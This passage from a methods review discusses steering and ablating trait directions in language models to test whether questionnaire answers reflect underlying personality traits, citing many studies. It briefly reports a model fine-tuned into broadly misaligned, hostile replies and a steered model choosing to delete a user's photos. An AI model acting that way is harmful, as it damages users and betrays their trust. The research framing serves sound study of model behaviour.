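| "I don't talk a lot" | −0.5 | −0.20 (0.4) | −0.40 (0.8) | +0.06 (−0.12) |
| Change in scale score | | +0.23 | +0.46 | +0.69 |

The scale score rises in a straight line, even though extraversion does not increase between doses 2 and 3. The ratios agree only at the first two doses. When the effects of dose 3 are plotted against the loadings, they lie on a line with a slope of 0.8 and an intercept of 0.46. The slope shows that the trait has stayed where it was at dose 2, and the intercept shows that the rest of the increase comes from the model agreeing more with every item.

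A researcher who pooled the three doses would reject a single cause and might miss that the single-cause explanation works well at lower doses. Choosing the doses after seeing the ratios would be just as misleading, because almost any vector might pass at some dose by luck. It is better to fix the range in advance using a separate check, such as whether the model can still write fluently about an unrelated subject.

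Very small doses are also uninformative if the researcher samples answers, because the effects may be smaller than the sampling noise. Computing the average rating directly from the output probabilities removes this noise.

### Doses that break the model

Any model stops producing coherent text if the trait direction is added strongly enough. Frising and Balcells found that Llama's responses turned into gibberish when α, the strength of the addition, went above 0.4 or below −0.4. Their unit for α differs from the one based on averages, so these limits cannot be compared across studies.

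Steering can leave a model unable to write a sentence, but a questionnaire won't reveal this if the software accepts only the five permitted answers, because the model will still complete every item. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* therefore used a written test alongside the questionnaire and stopped increasing the steering strength when fluency fell, for example when average fluency dropped below 95% of its level without steering. The strengths were still large. In Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest effects on conscientiousness came at 7 to 9 units, which probably pushed the activations far beyond those of the statements used to define the direction.

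Damage to the model can also look like a change in a trait. Suppose a model starts with an agreeableness score of 4.6 on a scale of 1 to 5, and a large push toward low agreeableness makes it choose ratings at random. Its score will fall to about 3, as if it had become less agreeable. An equally large push toward high agreeableness helps to distinguish the two. If the direction represents the trait, this push should raise the score or leave it near 5, but if it damages the model, the score will fall again.

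### Choosing among ten statements

Frising and Balcells tested their extraversion direction by asking the model to choose, from five extraverted and five introverted statements, the five that described it best. With the most reliable version of the direction, the model's choices shifted steadily from introverted to extraverted statements as they added more of it. A general tendency to agree cannot explain this shift, because the model always had to choose five statements.

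The choices changed in unevenly spaced steps. A smooth change in the model could still produce this pattern, since a statement is either chosen or not. But the format makes the proportionality test hard to apply. Each extraverted statement that enters the list pushes an introverted one out, so whether one statement is chosen can change because of a change in another. Rating each statement separately would avoid this dependence.

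The test items also overlapped with the material used to derive the direction. Frising and Balcells report that five of the ten statements came from the questionnaire that the characters had answered, but six appear in their list of its items, including "I am the life of the party" and "I don't talk a lot". The character descriptions consisted of explanations of answers to those same items, so the direction may partly represent agreement with these sentences. If the model's answers to the six shared statements switched at smaller doses than its answers to the four new ones, that would suggest this problem, although differences in loading could have the same effect.

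They also gave the model adjectives known to indicate high or low levels of each trait, a test in which shared wording is less of a concern. The directions separated the high adjectives from the low ones well, especially in the middle and later layers. This shows that a direction can be used to read a trait from the activations, but it doesn't show that adding the direction changes the trait.

When the prompt also described an extraverted character, steering had no visible effect at any dose. The choices may already have been too extraverted for positive doses to change them, but negative doses should have made them more introverted. Either the description had raised extraversion further than the vector could lower it, or it affected the choices through a different mechanism. Steering also had little effect on longer written answers, which Frising and Balcells judged by reading them.

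The way Frising and Balcells added the vector may partly explain this weakness. They added it only at the last token of the prompt (a token is a word or part of a word), while the description remained in the context throughout. *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* added its vectors at every token the model wrote, and found that adding them less often weakened the effect. Its vectors changed written answers more than a strong persona prompt did in 11 of the 14 models, and combining the two worked better than either alone in 13.

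However, that study used the same 1,000 statements to define the directions and to train the programs that scored the written answers. These programs supplied the scores as the researchers varied how much of each direction they added, so a direction that merely made the model write sentences resembling the statements would have produced good curves. The researchers acknowledge that the programs are biased, and they used GPT-5.1 to score the final comparison with prompting, but the near-linear curves still rely on the programs' scores.

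### Random directions

Any large enough disturbance might change a model's ratings, so researchers need to compare a trait direction with other vectors of the same length, added at the same layers and tokens. Martorell and Bianchi (2026) made this comparison in *Don't Ask* for four temporary states (happiness, interest, focus and impulsiveness) in eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. To find a direction for happiness, they told a model to be profoundly happy or profoundly sad, had it answer neutral questions, and took the difference between the average activations under the two instructions, giving less weight to activations that varied a lot.

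They then asked the models to rate each state from 0 to 9 while adding or subtracting the corresponding direction. The ratings shifted significantly, and as expected, in 25 of the 32 model-state combinations. Ratings differed by an average of 0.9 to 2.1 points between the negative and positive doses, depending on the state.

The experiment was repeated with 20 random directions in the two smallest Llama models. Four of the eight trait directions had a larger effect than all 20 random ones. A direction no better than random would have a 1 in 21 chance of this, so the expected number among eight is about 0.4. This result is good evidence that some trait directions affect the ratings more than random directions do. But each of the other four had an effect no larger than that of at least one random direction, so shifting the ratings the expected way is not enough by itself to show that a trait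 direction differs from a random one.

Random directions are also a fairly weak control. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, a random vector of length 1 typically has a component of only about 1/64 along any particular direction, so most of it may lie in directions to which the model is not very sensitive. A direction that separates formal from informal writing would be a stricter control, because it reflects a real difference between texts. Researchers could also shuffle the trait scores among the characters and calculate a direction from the shuffled data as usual. This would show how large an effect the procedure produces when the scores are unrelated to the trait.

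The best way to test a claim about one trait is to compare the effect of adding its direction with the effects of adding directions for other traits. If adding the direction for interest raises happiness ratings as much as adding the direction for happiness does, both directions may be acting on something more general, such as enthusiasm.

### Whether a rating reflects its own state

Martorell and Bianchi also measured each state without steering, by calculating how far the activations lay along its direction during 100 conversations. A happiness rating should be more closely associated with this measure of happiness than with the measures of interest, focus or impulsivity. After the models had read the rating question, the rating was most closely associated with the measure of its own state in only 9 of the 32 combinations of model and state, and picking one of the four measures at random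 would give about eight. In Llama 8B, a difference of one standard deviation in measured interest went with a difference of 0.77 standard deviations in the happiness rating, compared with 0.10 for measured happiness.

The ratings did better than chance on a finer measure. Martorell and Bianchi compared how strongly each rating was associated with its own state and with the other state it was most strongly associated with, and the gap was smaller than when they shuffled the states. The four directions were only partly similar, so they were not simply four measurements of the same thing. Still, the ratings of the four states rose and fell together more than the measured states did, as they would if a general tendency to give high or low numbers affected all four.

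Asking the question also changed the state it was supposed to measure, by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with the same point in a conversation that continued normally. A question about the length of the last reply changed it just as much, so the mention of feelings was not the cause. Where ratings were clearly associated with the measured state, the state before the question explained an average of 2.0% of their variance, and the state after it explained 13.6%. Part of the 13.6% may reflect the rating itself, because the model is about to answer at that point.

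In a steering experiment, a direction found in ordinary replies is therefore added to activations that the questionnaire has already shifted substantially. The direction may affect ratings and conversation differently, so researchers have to test both. Martorell and Bianchi did. To test the effect on replies, they had another model compare pairs steered in opposite directions, and it picked the reply steered towards the named state in 63–97% of cases. The directions affected both replies and ratings, but the evidence that a rating reflects one specific state is weak.

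### Which other answers move

Researchers can test whether each direction mainly changes its own trait by adding the directions one at a time and measuring every trait each time. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* did this for 16 subscales from seven questionnaires, on subjects such as empathy, loneliness and satisfaction with life. The researchers derived the directions by regression on activations from prompts containing the answers of 272 real people. They then recorded how adding each direction changed the answers on every subscale, which gave a 16-by-16 table.

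They compared this table with the correlations among the people's own scores. First they subtracted the average of each row and column, so that a match could not come from a direction that raised every answer or a subscale that rose whichever direction they added. In one run with Llama 8B, the remaining pattern correlated with the human one at 0.28 (p = 0.009). In another, which used difference of means for nine directions, the correlation was 0.14 and not statistically significant (p = 0.216). Results in other models depended on the layer and on how the researchers calculated the directions.

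The researchers say that this does not demonstrate mediation, meaning that the model normally uses these directions to work out one set of answers from another. Adding a direction can change the answers even if the model does not normally use it. Another of their results also gives reason to doubt mediation. They compared the similarities between directions with the correlations between human scores and found a match of 0.66 in the assistant version of Qwen 14B but only 0.13 in its base version. Yet base and assistant models could be about equally good at predicting people's answers. The base models may use directions that this method missed. Removing a direction tests more directly than adding one whether the model needs it.

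*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* uses an index, λ, to summarise how steering one trait affects the others. For every pair of traits, the researchers correlated the target trait's score with the other trait's score over the ten doses. They averaged the correlations for raising and lowering the target, then averaged the absolute values over all pairs. λ was 0.7 in Gemma 12B and Qwen3-1.7B, 0.6 in Gemma 27B and Qwen3-32B, and 0.4 in Qwen3-8B.

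The paper describes λ as the movement of other traits per unit of steering, but λ is based on correlations, which do not measure the size of a movement. A straight-line fall in neuroticism of 0.01 points as extraversion rose would count as much as a fall of a whole point. The researchers also used only curves for which a straight line explained at least 75% of the variance, which guaranteed that any two curves would have a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value.

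λ mostly reflects whether a side effect reverses when the dose does. If neuroticism falls as extraversion rises and rises as extraversion falls, both correlations are negative and their average stays large. If neuroticism falls whether extraversion rises or falls, as it would with drift, the correlations have opposite signs and mostly cancel out. The values of 0.4 to 0.7 therefore suggest that many of the side effects reversed with the target and were not just drift. But this applies only to the roughly straight curves, and 44% of the curves for untargeted traits were excluded because they were not straight enough.

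The side effects only partly resembled the relationships between traits in people. Psychologists often find that agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism occur together, as do extraversion and openness. The researchers tested four of these pairs in each model and counted a match only if the relationship had the expected sign when they steered either trait in either direction. The pairs matched in 46% of cases. Agreeableness and conscientiousness matched in ten of the 13 models, but neuroticism and conscientiousness matched in only one. The criterion is strict, and human correlations are an uncertain guide to causal effects, so a failure to match does not show that the trait directions are wrong.

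*Do Personality Traits Interfere?* (2026) reports that steering one trait still changed others after the trait directions were made perpendicular to each other, and that this correction could weaken the intended effect. Under the approximation for small doses, the effect of an extraversion vector on a neuroticism item depends on which changes in the activations affect the answer to that item. These changes need not lie along the direction that best separates neurotic texts from calm ones, so an extraversion vector perpendicular to that direction can still change the answer. Similarly, the regression directions that Frising and Balcells found were already nearly perpendicular, but their effects may still not be independent.

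Steering can also have side effects beyond personality, which a questionnaire about the steered emotion would not measure. *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, a separate study despite its similar title, found that steering models towards joy made them less resistant to false claims and less aware of privacy. Steering them towards anger made them more toxic but less likely to leak information.

### From ratings to behaviour

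Zhang and colleagues followed the effects of steering from activations to social behaviour in one 8-billion-parameter model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. For each Big Five trait, they wrote 500 pairs of reactions to everyday situations. Both reactions in a pair began with the same situation, but one was typical of someone high on the trait and the other of someone low on it. Matching the situations removes some irrelevant differences that a simple comparison of outgoing and reserved texts would include.

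The feature chosen for extraversion was active in 429 of the extraverted reactions and 110 of the introverted ones. In versions rewritten with different vocabulary and grammar, the counts were 446 and 148, so the feature did not depend much on particular words. The feature for neuroticism depended on them more, and its counts changed from 322 and 48 to 252 and 101.

A candidate feature qualified if steering with it clearly changed the trait on at least one question, so some could have qualified by luck. The researchers then tested the chosen features on separate situations in which a user asks for advice and the model has to explain its reasoning and pick an option. Steering moved the model's choices towards either end of each trait while its responses remained valid. Checking validity matters because the researchers scored only valid responses. If steering had damaged the model, the few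 valid responses left could have given a misleading score.

On a benchmark of social intelligence, steering with the same features also improved some of the model's interpersonal abilities and worsened others. Zhang and colleagues consider these patterns consistent with research on human personality. But that research links each trait to many strengths and weaknesses, so some agreement would be easy to find after the fact.

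As with fine-tuning, adding a vector could change ratings and behaviour separately, and comparing layers helps to test this. If one trait caused both changes, the vector should usually affect behaviour and questionnaire answers most at the same layers. In *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, effects on written answers generally peaked in the middle layers, but effects on the questionnaire showed no clear pattern. The effects also differed in size. In Qwen3-1.7B, the strongest steering against conscientiousness lowered the score for written answers by 2.3 points and the questionnaire score by only 1.2. The vector may have changed a trait that the questionnaire measures badly, or it may have affected the choice of a rating and the content of a written answer through different mechanisms.

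## Removing a trait direction from the activations

Ablation can test whether a model ordinarily uses a trait direction to produce its answers, which adding the direction cannot. If v̂ is the trait direction scaled to length 1, ablation replaces the activations h with

h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂

The product h · v̂ measures how far the activations h lie along the trait direction v̂. Subtracting that multiple of v̂ gives h′ = h − (h · v̂)v̂, which has no component along v̂. For example, with two activations, h = (3, 1) and v̂ = (0.6, 0.8) give h · v̂ = 2.6, so h′ = (1.44, −1.08) and h′ · v̂ = 0.

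Suppose a persona prompt moves a model's activations m units along the trait direction v̂, and adding one unit of v̂ changes the rating of item i by gᵢ. If the changes are small, ablating v̂ removes about mgᵢ from the prompt's effect on that item. A steering experiment measures only gᵢ, but the effect of ablation also depends on m. If m is zero, steering along v̂ can still change the answers, but v̂ plays no part in the prompt's effect.

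### The same fraction on every item

To test whether a trait causes the answers, a researcher can induce the trait with a prompt or fine-tuning, ablate its direction, and measure how much of the effect on each item remains. If the prompt acts only through the trait, and ablation removes three-quarters of the change in the trait, the effect on item i falls from λᵢΔη to 0.25λᵢΔη, where λᵢ is the item's loading and Δη is the original change in the trait. The effect on every item falls by 75%, so the researcher doesn't need to know the loadings.

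The table shows invented effects of a prompt on three ratings, in points, with the percentage that ablation removes in parentheses.

| Item | Effect of the prompt | After ablation, if one trait causes all three | After ablation, if the direction affects only one item |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am the life of the party" | 1.2 | 0.3 (75%) | 0.3 (75%) |
| "I start conversations" | 0.9 | 0.225 (75%) | 0.9 (0%) |
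| "I feel comfortable around people" | 0.6 | 0.15 (75%) | 0.6 (0%) |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.225 (75%) | 0.6 (33%) |

If ablation changes only the answer to the first item, the direction may represent parties rather than extraversion. Someone who saw only the average across items might think ablation had removed a third of the trait's effect.

If ablation reduces the prompt's effect by different percentages on different items, that can also show that the prompt affects some answers without going through the trait. Suppose the prompt's effect on the party item is 1.2 points, with 0.8 coming from the trait and 0.4 from wording the prompt shares with the item. Ablating three-quarters of the trait's effect leaves 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6 points, so the effect on this item falls by 50%, while the effect on items without shared wording falls by 75%.

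The experiment needs four conditions, with and without the prompt and with and without ablation, because ablation can change the answers by itself. Suppose the party item's average rating is 3.0 without the prompt and 4.2 with it, and ablation lowers these ratings to 2.6 and 2.9. Ablation has then reduced the prompt's effect from 1.2 to 0.3. A researcher who compared the 2.9 with the original 3.0 would wrongly conclude that ablation had eliminated the effect.

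Even if ablation shrinks all the effects by the same percentage, they may not come from a single trait, because ablation might damage the model so that it responds less to any prompt. To check for this, the researcher can ablate the extraversion direction while a prompt targets an unrelated trait. If the model isn't damaged in this way, that prompt should keep most of its effect.

Ablation might also stop the model from processing the word "outgoing" in the prompt. Fine-tuning avoids this problem because it needs no such prompt. A researcher who uses a prompt can limit the ablation to when the model reads and answers the item. Even then, the direction might represent a request for extraverted answers, which could affect every item in the same proportions as the trait would.

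### The nearest experiments with questionnaires

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run this experiment item by item on a personality questionnaire. Experiments that combine trait directions with questionnaires usually add the directions rather than remove them, as *PERSONA* (2026) does with a 44-item Big Five questionnaire.

Harada and Hamada (2026), in *Psychological Concept Neurons*, found units in a model that each responded selectively to items about one Big Five trait, then set these units to unusually high or low values. They measured how this changed the model's classification of items by trait, not its self-ratings, and a model could become worse at classifying extraversion items without becoming less extraverted.

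The closest experiment is by Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*. They used nine methods to build directions for risk-taking and added these directions to four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured self-reports with a Big Five questionnaire and another about risky activities. They measured behaviour with the card game described earlier and a game in which the model earns more by pumping up a balloon that may burst.

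Directions built from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed self-reports in 31 of 40 combinations of method, model and questionnaire, but never changed behaviour. Directions built from the model's own choices in the games changed behaviour in all 16 combinations, but had weak and inconsistent effects on self-reports. Only directions built from instructions about the games, such as "Take maximum risks", often changed both.

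Kocielnik and colleagues tested whether the last result reflects one tendency to take risks that affects both answers and behaviour. They subtracted from these directions whatever they shared with irrelevant cues, such as a preference for larger numbers, and only 32% of the effect on behaviour remained. The directions that changed behaviour kept 92–102% of their effects when the researchers removed those that changed self-reports, and vice versa. Separate mechanisms therefore seem to produce most of what these models report about risk and most of what they do.

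The researchers induced risk-taking by steering rather than with a prompt, and reported scores for whole scales. Their results therefore don't show whether removing the trait direction weakened the effect on every item by the same fraction.

### Comparison with random directions

Removing any direction could disturb a model, so ablation needs the same kind of control as steering. *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) is a good example. Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice, which made it behave badly more generally. In response to eight general questions, 21.4% of its replies were coherent but misaligned, meaning broadly harmful or hostile to human interests. They found a direction for this behaviour by comparing the average activations on misaligned and aligned replies.

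Removing the direction from a band of layers cut the rate to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing a misalignment direction that came from training on insecure code did not get rid of the behaviour either. The behaviour therefore seems to have depended on the model's own direction in particular.

Removing the direction from every layer lowered the rate further, to 3.1%, but also made the replies less coherent. Incoherent replies didn't count as misaligned, so some of this further drop may reflect damage to the model.

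This experiment has two of the three parts of the mediation design, since fine-tuning induced a tendency and ablation removed more than half of its effect. But Drake and Eberstadt report a single rate across all eight questions, so misaligned replies could have become rarer on every question, or disappeared on some and stayed as common on the rest.

Removing other directions has much less effect, even when they separate high and low levels of a trait well. Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, studied two kinds of empathy in three models' replies: recognition, which means showing an understanding of what someone feels, and resonance, which means responding with warmth or concern. Jisun found directions that distinguished replies high and low in each kind, then removed one direction at a time from every layer and compared the effects with those of removing five random directions.

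In Llama and Qwen, removing either direction lowered empathy ratings no more than removing random directions did. But these tests used only 15 prompts, so they could only detect drops of about one point or more on a seven-point scale.

The clearest exception was recognition in Gemma. Across 50 prompts, removing the recognition direction lowered GPT-4o's ratings of recognition by 0.40 points more than removing random directions did. Removing it also shortened the replies from 100 words to 66, and GPT-4o tended to rate longer replies higher. After adjustment for length, the drop was only 0.13 and no longer statistically significant. There was stronger evidence from a separate program trained to detect empathy, whose recognition score fell from 0.31 to 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 2. Adjusting for length made little difference to that result.

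Adding and removing a direction did not always give matching results. In Qwen, adding the resonance direction raised the resonance score by 0.29 on the 0-to-2 scale, but removing it had no detectable effect. This could happen if replies are sensitive to movement along the direction (gᵢ is large) but ordinary prompts hardly move the activations along it (m is small). In Gemma, adding the recognition direction had no measurable effect, though the program that scored the replies may have been too insensitive to detect one.

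### Removing one attribute to test another

Ablation can also show whether an answer depends on something it shouldn't. In *Value Entanglement* (Cho, Li and Leshinskaya, 2026), the researchers wrote 68 sentences whose grammar and moral content varied independently. People's ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (0.05), but a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's ratings correlated at 0.46. On a scale from −10 to 10 for grammar, the model gave −3.77 to a grammatical sentence about abandoning one's children and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water projects.

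The researchers then ablated the direction for morality. As expected, the correlation between the model's moral ratings and people's fell, from 0.92 to 0.68. Ablating the direction in the middle layers also made the model's grammar ratings agree more with people's. In a similar test with objects, the correlation between the model's ratings of economic value and the real prices rose from 0.20 to as much as 0.55, depending on the layer. Ratings of unrelated qualities, such as the size of animals, did not change consistently, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation.

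The same method could separate extraversion from cheerfulness. If a prompt makes a model seem both more outgoing and happier, a researcher could remove a direction for cheerfulness and see how much of the effect on the extraversion items remains.

However, Cho and colleagues did not simply remove the moral direction. Ordinary ablation gave unreliable results when they tested it, so they subtracted twice as much:

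h′ = h − 2(h · v̂)v̂

Subtracting twice the activations' component along the direction reverses that component, so activations that had marked an action as good now mark it as bad. For small changes, this doubles the effect of ordinary ablation, making it easier to detect. But it gives the model misleading information instead of only withholding information, so the results don't show how the model would rate the sentences without the direction.

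### Checking that the direction is gone

An ablation can also remove less than the researcher intended. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026), in *The Pain Axis*, found a direction for pain in 25 open models by comparing sentences about painful situations with sentences about topics such as fear, anger and harmless sensations. They removed this direction in several ways and measured how much of it remained at each layer while the models replied.

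The most reliable method changed the weights. They replaced every matrix W that writes to the activations passed between layers with

W′ = W − v̂v̂ᵀW

which prevents the matrix from writing anything along v̂. The remaining component was zero at every layer. Another method, which removed a different direction at each layer as the model ran, reduced the component by only about 40%. The directions it removed didn't line up with the one the researchers were measuring. Without this check, they might have mistaken an incomplete ablation for evidence that the direction didn't matter.

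Even completely removing the pain direction had little effect on how 24 of the 25 models replied to hostile messages, such as insults and repeated rejections of their work. The exception, a small Gemma model, began to treat hostility as a joke. It did so in 26 of 100 replies after the researchers removed two versions of the pain direction, but never after they removed a fear direction or a random one.

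Tagliabue and colleagues warn that these null results may not be very informative, because the unaltered models showed no distress that ablation could have reduced. Adding the direction had large effects. In one experiment, a fine-tuned 32-billion-parameter Qwen model could press a button that deleted a user's photos or one that did nothing. It chose to delete the photos 75% of the time with the pain direction added, 13% of the time with random directions added, and never without steering.

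The mediation design avoids this problem by first creating an effect to remove. For example, a researcher could use a story or a prompt to make a model report distress, then test whether removing the pain direction reduces those reports.

### Backup pathways

A direction can affect a model's answers even if removing it changes nothing. Suppose a model represents extraversion along two directions, and either one is enough to raise its score on the party item by 1.2 points. Removing either direction alone leaves the whole effect in place. Only removing both would show that the answer depends on them.

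Later layers can also rebuild what the researcher removed, especially with a persona prompt, because the prompt is still in the context and they can draw on it again. Removing the direction at every layer and token makes this harder, and Kocielnik and colleagues included such a test. Cho and colleagues changed only one layer at a time, which may partly explain why the moral ratings still correlated with people's at 0.68.

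A trait may involve more than one direction. Drake and Eberstadt compared misalignment directions from four kinds of harmful training. After they corrected for similarity in the activations that was unrelated to misalignment, the cosines between these directions were only 0.03 to 0.27. Some of the misaligned replies that remained after ablation may therefore have come from other directions.

Researchers can remove several directions at once, but this makes them more likely to remove something unrelated to the trait. Tagliabue and colleagues controlled for this by comparing the effect of removing a group of pain directions with that of removing a random group of the same size.

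Separate directions also complicate the comparison between items. Suppose extraversion affects two directions, and the party item depends on one while the item about starting conversations depends on the other. Removing the first direction would lower only the answer to the party item, as in the last column of the table, even though extraversion causes both answers. Unequal percentages therefore show that the answers don't depend only on the ablated direction, but the same trait could still cause them all.

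Removing a trait direction during training can strengthen the trait. When Drake and Eberstadt steered a smaller Qwen model away from its misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the rate of misaligned replies rose from 24% to 50%. Steering along random directions didn't raise it. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that the training compensated by strengthening the tendency that the steering was suppressing. To test whether a fine-tuned trait acts through a direction, researchers should therefore remove the direction after training.

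### Different vectors with the same effect

Even a direction that reliably changes the answers need not be the trait. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) explain why. For small doses, adding αv to the activations changes the model's outputs by about αJv, where the matrix J describes how each output responds to each activation. If some other vector v₀ has no effect on the outputs, so that Jv₀ = 0, then

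J(v + v₀) = Jv

Adding v + v₀ therefore has the same effect as adding v. Infinitely many vectors have this effect, and the outputs alone are not enough to determine which of them represents the trait.

The problem is severe for questionnaires because they have few items. A 60-item questionnaire produces 60 ratings, while a model may have 4,096 activations at each layer. Under the same approximation, at least 4,036 independent directions change none of the ratings, so a researcher could add any mixture of them to a trait direction without affecting the results.

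Venkatesh and Kurapath also tested the idea on five traits, including politeness and agreeableness, in two models. They added random vectors perpendicular to each trait direction and had other programs score the resulting text. On average, the scores differed by only 0.12 to 0.13 standard deviations from those with the original direction.

These experiments are weaker evidence than the mathematics. The random vectors typically changed the models' outputs by more than half as much as steering had, even though the text scores hardly changed. In another test, two ways of finding a sentiment direction gave vectors that pointed partly in opposite directions (a cosine of −0.54) but led to similar scores. The scores would also be similar if neither vector had much effect on them.

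Ablation can distinguish between some vectors that have the same effect in steering. Suppose a rating depends only on the first of two activations, and a prompt raises that activation by 1. Adding (1, 0) or (1, 5) changes the rating by the same amount, because both vectors raise the first activation by 1. But ablating the direction of (1, 0) removes the prompt's whole effect on the rating, while ablating the direction of (1, 5) removes only 1/26 of it (about 4%).

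Ablation cannot separate two things that the prompt always changes together. Suppose the first activation represents extraversion, the second represents cheerfulness, and only extraversion affects the rating. If a prompt raises both by 1, ablating the mixed direction (1, 1) removes the whole effect, just as ablating the extraversion direction (1, 0) does. With a prompt describing a gloomy extravert, which raises only the first activation, ablating the mixed direction would remove only half of the effect, while ablating the extraversion direction would still remove all of it.
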